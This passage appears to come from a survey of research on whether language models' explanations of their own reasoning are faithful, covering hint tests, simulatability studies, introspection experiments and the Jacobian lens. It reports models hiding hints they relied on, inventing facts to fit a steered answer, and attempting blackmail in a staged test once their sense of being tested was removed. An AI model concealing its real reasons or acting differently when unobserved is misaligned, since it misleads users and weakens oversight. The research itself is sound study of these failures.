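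The models' explanations least often mentioned hints that applied social pressure, such as pressure to defer to an expert or stay consistent, and most often mentioned hints that involved breaking rules. Young had expected subtle hints to be mentioned least. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

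DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge counted a broader range of statements as admitting a hint. Even within Young's study, two ways of judging the professor hint gave very different results. The main judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 53.9%, while a method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor said" gave 97.3%. A model can mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently. A percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the judge accepted as an admission.

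Young also searched the reasoning traces and final answers for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this systematic suppression, which may be too strong because keyword searches are crude and a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the trace. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer will rarely learn about the hint.

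### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests overstate the problem. A model computes many things in parallel, and any short text about them must leave something out, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then examined the same cases in three other ways.

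The first check was to replace the written reasoning with three dots and see whether the answer changed. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of the cases that the hint test had classed as unfaithful, and in one setting it changed in 60%. A related method trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning. In one of the models, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases where this method applied.

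They also sampled the reasoning many times. If *n* samples switch to the hinted answer and *c* of them admit the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen samples admits it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 20 samples, of which two admit the hint, one draw has a 10% chance of including an admission and ten draws have a 76% chance. For the professor hint, this measure rose to almost 90% for one model with 16 draws but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in data tags or in a pattern of black squares, it hardly rose at all.

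Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning reflects the hint every time but only sometimes mentions it. They may be right, but the formula rises with *k* whenever at least one sample mentions the hint, so a rise is weak evidence for their interpretation. The flat results show that some hints almost never appear in the reasoning, however often someone asks, and most users read only one sample.

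Their third method is the most informative. Adding a hint can change the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate these effects, they combined prompts and reasoning from different runs. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning),

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning).

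The old reasoning comes from the run without the hint, and the new reasoning from the run with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, and using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.45. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

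This still does not make it a good explanation. Suppose a lender's chatbot reads an applicant's postcode and then writes three paragraphs about a weak income, which make a refusal more likely. The applicant doesn't learn about the postcode, even though the paragraphs are part of the cause. Calling the explanation "incomplete" also understates what is missing. The hint test keeps only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so an explanation that omits it is missing a deciding factor. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they regard any notable amount of it as a dangerous risk.

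### Answers the model settles in advance

If a model has an answer before it writes out its reasoning, the reasoning can only justify that answer or overturn it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for these early answers in the activations of five small models. The models answered two-option questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a historical statement contains an anachronism.

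The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They subtracted the average activation for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers across 500 training questions, then measured how well the resulting direction predicted the final answers to new questions. The table gives the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher on this direction than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

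| Task | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Logic is the exception because the models need the written steps there. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4% of the logic questions correctly without a chain of thought and 89.6% with one. On anachronisms, the chain only raised its accuracy from 87.4% to 87.8%. This supports the view, which Barez and colleagues also discuss, that a chain of thought is more likely to be part of the real computation when the task is too hard to do without one.

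To test whether the direction also influences the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models towards the opposite answer by adding the direction to the activations at every token as the models wrote their reasoning and answers. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than steering equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the first.

The model sometimes invented facts in its reasoning to fit the flipped answer. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, a model that had first answered correctly then wrote that Messi is a basketball player and so reached the wrong conclusion. In other cases, the model stated only true facts but gave an answer that did not follow from them. At high strengths, the reasoning often became incoherent.

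These results don't fully establish that the models had decided on an answer. The researchers also intervened on the tokens of the final answer, so some of the flips may have nothing to do with the reasoning. The direction may also represent a general idea such as "implausible", which would be enough to determine the answer without being a decision. On a reasoning model, the method could partly predict the answers but had little success in changing them.

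The invented facts were still plausible. Each step in the Messi answer followed from the one before, and anyone who had not heard of him would have found it convincing.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues turn these problems into four conditions that a chain of thought should meet before anyone treats it as a faithful explanation. The triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm can illustrate them:

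- *Causal relevance* means that changing a step would change the answer. If someone replaces "the long side is 13" with a false statement and the model still answers 30 cm, that step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence* means that the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that copies 32 into its last step, without mentioning where the number came from, breaks this condition.
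- *Completeness* means that the chain names every cause that was critical to the answer. It need not list every internal calculation.
- *Soundness* means that the steps follow proper standards, such as the rules of logic.

Barez and colleagues call these conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model may itself reason badly. The second statement seems right. If a model reaches a wrong answer by an unsound argument and writes down exactly that argument, its explanation is faithful, although soundness still matters for deciding whether to accept the answer.

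The four conditions separate failures that a single score would lump together. Claude's account of 36 + 59 is incomplete because it leaves out the estimate. A model that works out the long side as 16, then uses 13 in the next line without comment, has skipped a correction that the answer needed. A reader can spot the second failure from the text alone but needs access to the activations to spot the first.

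To find out how much researchers rely on such text, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts. GPT-4o classified each preprint's claims from excerpts. In 21.7% of the preprints, a central method or safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation; for instance, a method might diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning. Another 15.2% presented the chain to readers as an explanation without building on it.

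The share of papers that depended on the chain was higher in some sensitive fields. It was 14 of 35 in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and 3 of 13 in law and finance. These numbers are small, and the survey covers only papers that already featured the technique. The share did not fall during the survey period, but that period ends in mid-2025, so the survey can't show whether more recent warnings have changed what researchers do.

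Barez and colleagues still value chains of thought for communication and for monitoring, since a monitor can catch a model that writes about cheating even if the rest of its reasoning is incomplete. But they object to treating the text as sufficient evidence of how a model decided.

### The case for stated reasons

A different way to judge a stated reason is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this *simulatability*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that it is a better test than planting hints. The more capable models become, they expect, the less often hints will fool them, and a hint test has nothing to measure when the answer doesn't change. (Young's hints still changed about a third of the answers, so this has not yet happened for open models.)

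They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as follows:

1. Give the model a short profile and a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Record its answer and its explanation.
2. Take a second profile from the same data that differs from the first in at most two items, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Show another model, the *predictor*, both profiles and the first answer, and have it predict how the first model will answer for the second profile.
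4. Have the predictor do this again with the explanation as well.
5. Ask the first model about the second profile and compare.

The profiles came from seven data sets, one of moral dilemmas and the others on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs. Each data set supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, for a total of 7,000. Most of the second profiles were real records, which avoided the unrealistic combinations that can mislead LIME. The researchers used five predictors and averaged their results.

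If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors overall. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because the predictors had less room to improve. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

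All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to an accuracy improvement of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results were similar when the predictors read the model's reasoning trace instead of the explanation it gave to users. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but among the commercial models there was no clear link with size.

A gain of 100% is unrealistic because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them the same questions many times. Qwen3-32B reached 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B reached 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only part of the shortfall.

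The average also combines very different results across subjects, such as 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and data set, the explanations gave no measurable help or did harm.

### When the explanation misleads everyone

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. The smallest Qwen model had the highest rate, at 15.1%, while GPT-5.2 had 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.4%.

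In one dilemma, a car will kill four male pedestrians if it continues straight ahead and four female pedestrians if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This explanation implies that it would continue straight ahead whenever the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the men.

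The principle in the explanation fits the first answer but contradicts the second. The obvious alternative is that the pedestrians' sex decided both answers. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have contributed, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

When models predicted a person's income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second profile changed the person's education or occupation. Changes in race, sex or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the items that matter most for the task, so it would be wrong to assume that most misleading explanations conceal a bias.

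### Does the reason have to come from the model itself?

An explanation could help a predictor without containing any information about how the model works. Any sensible argument for "heart disease" shows which facts support that answer, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

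| Model family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has some knowledge of its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Most of these models write a reasoning trace before answering and could have drawn on that. The Gemma 3 models don't, but they still showed a small advantage.

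But the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the gain. Similarly, the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's paper gave much the same reasons as the participants. These explanations seem to be useful mostly because they draw on general knowledge about why someone would give that answer, and only slightly because the model has access to its own workings. A positive gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful, but much weaker evidence that the model observed its own decision.

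### What human readers gain

The predictors in that study were language models, but most explanations are meant for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

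The accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Their average confidence in those predictions rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils. A participant could apply that criterion directly when predicting how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

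Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained much more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of the questions, so they are a poor substitute for people in such tests. The explanations GPT-4 wrote after answering were about as useful to them as its chains of thought.

The human result doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues' result, because the two studies differ in several ways. GPT-4 is much older than the models in the larger study. The questions also differ in how much one explanation reveals about the next answer. The same criteria apply to two patients with similar profiles, so an explanation of the first diagnosis reveals a lot about the second, whereas a related general-knowledge question may depend on a fact that the explanation never mentions. The human study, with 28 participants,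 is also too small to measure a modest benefit precisely. Still, it doesn't support the assumption that explanations help people as much as they help language models.

### How both sets of results can be true

Hint tests and simulatability tests measure different things, so their results can seem to disagree. Suppose a lender uses a language model that usually decides by income but also refuses everyone from a few districts. Its explanations always refer to income. An analyst tests the explanations on 100 pairs of similar applications, and in 20 pairs the postcode determines the model's decision on the second application.

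| What decides the second application | Pairs | Predicted correctly without the explanation | Predicted correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 56 | 74 |
| Postcode | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 79 |

Overall accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, a normalized gain of 0.30, close to the better results that Mayne and colleagues found. In the second row, however, the explanations make the predictions much worse because they lead the reader to believe that only income matters. A hint test covers only cases like those in the second row, since researchers plant a cause and keep the answers it changed. It doesn't measure how often such causes occur in normal use. A simulatability test measures the overall effect, in which many ordinary cases can outweigh a few misleading ones.

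The choice between the two measures therefore depends on what the reader needs. Explanations with a gain of 0.30 are useful to a manager who wants to forecast how many applications the model will refuse next month, but they mislead an applicant from one of the refused districts. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested only situations where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open whether the result would hold for a model trying to hide them.

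## Training a model to describe its own workings

Language models seem to learn to explain themselves mainly from text in which people explain themselves, which may be why Claude described its addition the way a pupil would. Researchers can instead train a model on explanations of its own computation. They first answer questions about the model with other methods, such as labelling its features or patching its activations. Then they train a copy of the model to give the same answers in words.

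In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call the model under study the *target* and the model that learns to describe it the *explainer*. Training changes only the explainer, so the training answers stay valid. But an explainer that starts as a copy of the target ends up describing the model it was before training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense.

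### Features, patches and hints

One task is to describe what a feature responds to. Li and colleagues took sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B and their automatically generated labels from a public website. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word's vector, asked what it encodes, and trained the explainer to reply with the label. They held out 1,550 features for testing.

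Another task is to predict the effect of replacing an activation. The target model, here Qwen3-8B, receives the text "Paris is the capital of" and a short list of possible answers. The researchers replace one of its activations with one from a run that began with "Rome". The explainer receives the text, the new activation and the location where it is inserted, and must predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what.

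The last task turns the hint test into training data. The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without that line. The table shows how often each explainer's whole prediction was right.

| What the explainer predicts about Qwen3-8B | Trained copy of Qwen | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen |
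|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of deleting the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training clearly helps. Untrained Qwen predicted that deleting the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, but deleting it changed the answer in about two thirds. However, the question mentions the hint and asks about its effect, so the result doesn't show that a trained model would mention the hint if a user simply asked for its reasons.

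The patching score also depends only partly on the activation. When Li and colleagues trained an explainer without showing it the activation, it still got 59.9% right, so it could work out most of the answers from the text.

### Self-knowledge or similar activations?

If a model has privileged access to its own workings, a copy of that model should describe them better than a different model given the same training. Li and colleagues compared several explainers for the features of Llama-3.1-8B, using a judge model to rate how closely each description matched the feature's existing label. To test whether the explainers could go beyond labelled features, they also had them describe whole activations, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where else the same direction would be active.

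| Explainer | Match with feature labels (0–100) | Score on whole activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained further for chat | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
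| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy beat Qwen and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Li and colleagues present this result as evidence of privileged access. The copy also needed fewer examples to learn. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score on the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower.

However, two close relatives of the target matched the labels just as well as the copy did. Llama-3-8B is a separate model, but its activations for the same text are nearly the same as the target's, with a similarity of about 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. For Qwen the figure is about 0.001. More similar activations also went with a higher score for the 70B model. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needs a conversion table for the target's. Its score rose by ten points when the researchers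 first fitted that table to make the two models' activations agree.

In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the chat version of the model described the target better than a copy did, scoring 57.1 against the copy's 43.5. Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations predict good explanations. A copy has an advantage because it can already read the target's activations, but a closely related model can too, and neither has to observe itself to do so.

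The results on the hint task have an even simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, since it has the same knowledge and gaps. Its prediction will often be right even though it has learned nothing about how the hint took effect.

*Privileged access may also depend on the task.* Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Both improved at predicting themselves, but neither predicted itself better than the other model could after training on the same data. By contrast, Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling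 temperature no better than that of other models. Sampling temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations in every model family.

In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), training a model on explanations of its original behaviour also changed how it behaved. Its explanations then fitted the new behaviour better than the old, although every training example described the old. A second model, trained to explain the new behaviour from outside, explained it less well than the model itself did. This finding is harder to attribute to similarity, and it suggests that a model's explanations can follow changes in its behaviour, at least for the behaviours studied.

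### Learning the teacher's mistakes

A trained explainer is trained on labels from another method, so it can learn that method's errors too. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. About 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer, while about 43% scored zero because the labels were vague or wrong. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly wrote that the feature indicates comparisons or contrasts, but the label described technical terms about computation.

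Scattered errors like this do limited harm, because the explainer learns what most labels have in common. Its descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the original labels did (a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43). Systematic errors do more harm. If the label is "dogs" for features that respond to all pets, the explainer learns to write "dogs" too, and a judge who compares its description with the label gives it the top score.

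The explainer may also learn to write plausible descriptions without reading the activation. Training rewards it only for matching the reference wording, and guesses made without any activation scored 59.9%. Li and colleagues advise checking these descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a teacher whose answers are easier to verify. They masked each word of a text in turn and measured its influence on the model's prediction:

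influence = *p*(prediction, full text) − *p*(prediction, word masked).

Suppose the model classifies the sentence "I hate waking up early" as negative with a probability of 0.95. If masking "hate" lowers that to 0.40, the word's influence is 0.55. If masking "early" lowers it to 0.93, the influence is 0.02. The training answer is then "hate". After training, the researchers asked the model for the most important word in each new text, masked that word and checked whether the prediction flipped.

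For the smaller of two models, the share of sentiment predictions that flipped rose from 12.0% to 30.0% after training. This is fairly close to the limit, because few predictions depend on a single word. Even the training answers, which always name the most influential word, flipped only 34.2%, and since the task has just two labels, hardly any other choice of word could do better. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead left the share almost unchanged, at 12.6%.

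Doi and colleagues also trained models to flip a prediction by changing one word of the text. The larger model's success rate rose from 30.3% to 59.5% on sentiment, but fell from 24.3% to 19.2% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Training on one style of explanation generally improved the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a format. However, the teacher tests only one word at a time, so it will miss cases where either of two words would have been enough for the prediction.

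### Reporting a planted concept

Other researchers study whether models can report their internal states without such training. The correct answer is hard to know, so the researchers create the state themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to have new preferences and then improved the models' reports of those preferences with further training.

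Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted a concept directly in the activations in 2025. In this kind of test, researchers add the direction for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) keeps three rates apart:

- The *detection rate* is how often the model reports an injection when there is one.
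- The *false positive rate* is how often it reports one when there is none.
- The *introspection rate* is how often it both reports the injection and names the right concept.

A model that answers yes in 40 of 100 trials both with and without an injection is not detecting the injections. In that paper's main test, the model reported 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time.

Adding a direction can also make a model say yes for the wrong reason. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with control questions that an injection should not affect. In the small models it tested, the injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount for both (correlation 0.999), so the apparent detection was a general shift towards yes. The paper uses the term *causal bypassing* for interventions that produce a correct-looking report without passing through the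 state that the report describes.

Other tests avoid this problem. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injects the concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reads the earlier text, and switches the injection off before the model answers. It reports that the model could still detect the injection, with no special training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks the model which of several tokens received the injection, so a habit of saying yes doesn't help it answer correctly.

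Models detect an injection more easily than they name it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that they often guess a common word when pressed for the concept. Training greatly improves detection. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports training models on 500 concepts and testing them on 121 others. A trained Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which objects that such training may simply install a detector for this one task. Someone who wants reasons for an output needs the model to name the concept, since detecting that something is unusual does not explain the output.

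### The Jacobian lens

Instead of asking a model what it represents, researchers can look for internal content that it would be able to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this for several Claude models with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*:

1. Compute how a tiny change in each number of an activation would change each number in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these rates is called a Jacobian.
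2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives one table *J* for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation *a* by *J*, rescale the result, and multiply it by *W*<sub>U</sub>, the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

Without the rescaling, the scores are *W*<sub>U</sub> *J a*. Suppose *a* is (2, 1) and the rows of *J* are (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). Then *J a* is (1, 3). If the rows of *W*<sub>U</sub> are (0, 1) for "spider", (0.5, 0.5) for "web" and (1, 0) for "eight", the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the lens shows "spider" first.

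An activation may push the model towards a particular word in only one text. Averaging filters out such cases and leaves the words that the activation would make more likely across many contexts, now or later. Each token thus has its own direction at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

Their main intervention is a swap. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears nowhere in the text. If the activation contains

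3 × spider + 0.5 × ant + the rest,

the swap changes it to

0.5 × spider + 3 × ant + the rest.

After the swap, the model answers 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the direction for "spider" probably did not just encode the answer "8".

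Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed a model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. In the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly present.

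Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model's reports depend on the J-space in particular. They obtained concept directions by another method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and before it answered they replaced one of the two parts with the corresponding part for a different item. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5%.

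Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the injected-thought test. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it named lightning as the thought, and injections of this kind succeeded in most trials. This is weaker evidence of introspection than it looks, because the lens picks directions for making a word more likely later on, and the model's reply already began with a claim to have noticed something, so the model only had to supply the word. They point out that the model did not write "lightning" anywhere else in its reply, so the injection at least produced the word only where it answered the question.

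### What lies outside the J-space

Most of a model's activity does not show up in the lens. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, and the lens shows little but noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must have used the fact that the text was Spanish in all three tasks, but only the first two depended on the J-space. Similarly, the model can break lines at the right width without a character count appearing in the lens, though the count does appear when someone asks for it.

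When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its score on problems with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero when the removal was heaviest. Its score on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps.

If models report mainly from the J-space, they should be poor at describing what they compute elsewhere. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache connect this to Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59, though they consider the link not yet well documented. Their commentary is one of three that Anthropic invited and published together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They also doubt that the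 J-space holds 25 separate ideas, since several of the words usually belong to one topic. Later analyses supported them. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time.

In the second commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers accept that models have a privileged set of representations for reporting and reasoning. They are less certain that these representations form one connected system, as the paper's title implies. They also expect the lens to give a distorted picture of the representations, because a vocabulary may contain "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" as separate tokens but no token for "sheepdog".

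Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and tests with several languages worked. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model is weaker. In factual questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so he did not reproduce the result from Claude. Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing. He recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses, though he expects both misses and false alarms.

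Nanda is more sceptical about one of the paper's safety experiments. In a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda objects that removing the directions may only stop the model from writing such words, and that not having written "this is a test" may itself change how the model behaves. The results therefore do not settle whether an unspoken suspicion had kept the model from attempting blackmail.

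The lens can also show only single tokens. For "black hole" it may list "black", which also fits "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses these tokens as starting points. The model proposes phrases that begin with a listed token, and the method derives a direction for each phrase and compares it with the activation. Across five open models and 2,400 prompts with an unspoken concept, the right phrase reached the top ten 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a related lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore came from the model not proposing the right phrase.

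## When the model's concept has no human word

A search for phrases like "black hole" can only find concepts that people have already named. A model may also distinguish between inputs in a way that no word or familiar phrase describes, and then every available label is partly wrong.

Suppose a café trains a model to predict which crockery will chip in the dishwasher. One feature is active on 30 of the café's 50 cups and 20 of its 50 bowls. An analyst reporting this feature can choose between three kinds of wording.

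An *approximate label* is short but inaccurate. The F1 score measures how closely the pieces a word covers match the pieces that activate the feature. "Cup" scores 2 × 30 / (50 + 50) = 0.60 and "bowl" scores 0.40. "Cup or bowl" scores only slightly higher, at 2 × 50 / (100 + 50) = 0.67.

A long description can be more accurate. "Thin at the rim and wider than it is tall, unless it stands on a foot" might cover 50 pieces, 45 of them correctly, for a score of 0.90. But staff would have to repeat all of it every time they loaded the dishwasher.

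A *new word*, say "blim", is as short as "cup" and could fit the feature exactly. But it means nothing to the staff until someone teaches it by showing them examples of pieces that are blims and pieces that aren't. The café can check whether they have learned it by asking them to sort crockery they haven't seen before.

### Teaching as the test

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard of this kind in 1988. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he distinguished three kinds of machine learner:

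- A *weak* learner improves its predictions by learning from data.
- A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they could have on their own.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) makes the last comparison more precise by requiring the taught person to do better than someone who studies the same data alone. The café would therefore need a second group of staff to examine the same 100 pieces without the model's explanation.

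*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) gave the first experimental demonstration that people can apply a definition of a relation that a program has learned from examples, even when they cannot learn the relation from those examples themselves. The program used inductive logic programming, which learns rules in formal logic. Programs of this kind sometimes invent an intermediate concept and give it a meaningless name. In another experiment, such names affected how well people understood the rules, so using a made-up word such as "blim" could make a model's concept harder to teach.

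Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether an explanation can also do harm. They measured

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone.

If people with the explanation get 55% of new cases right and people without it get 65%, the effect is −10 points and the explanation is harmful.

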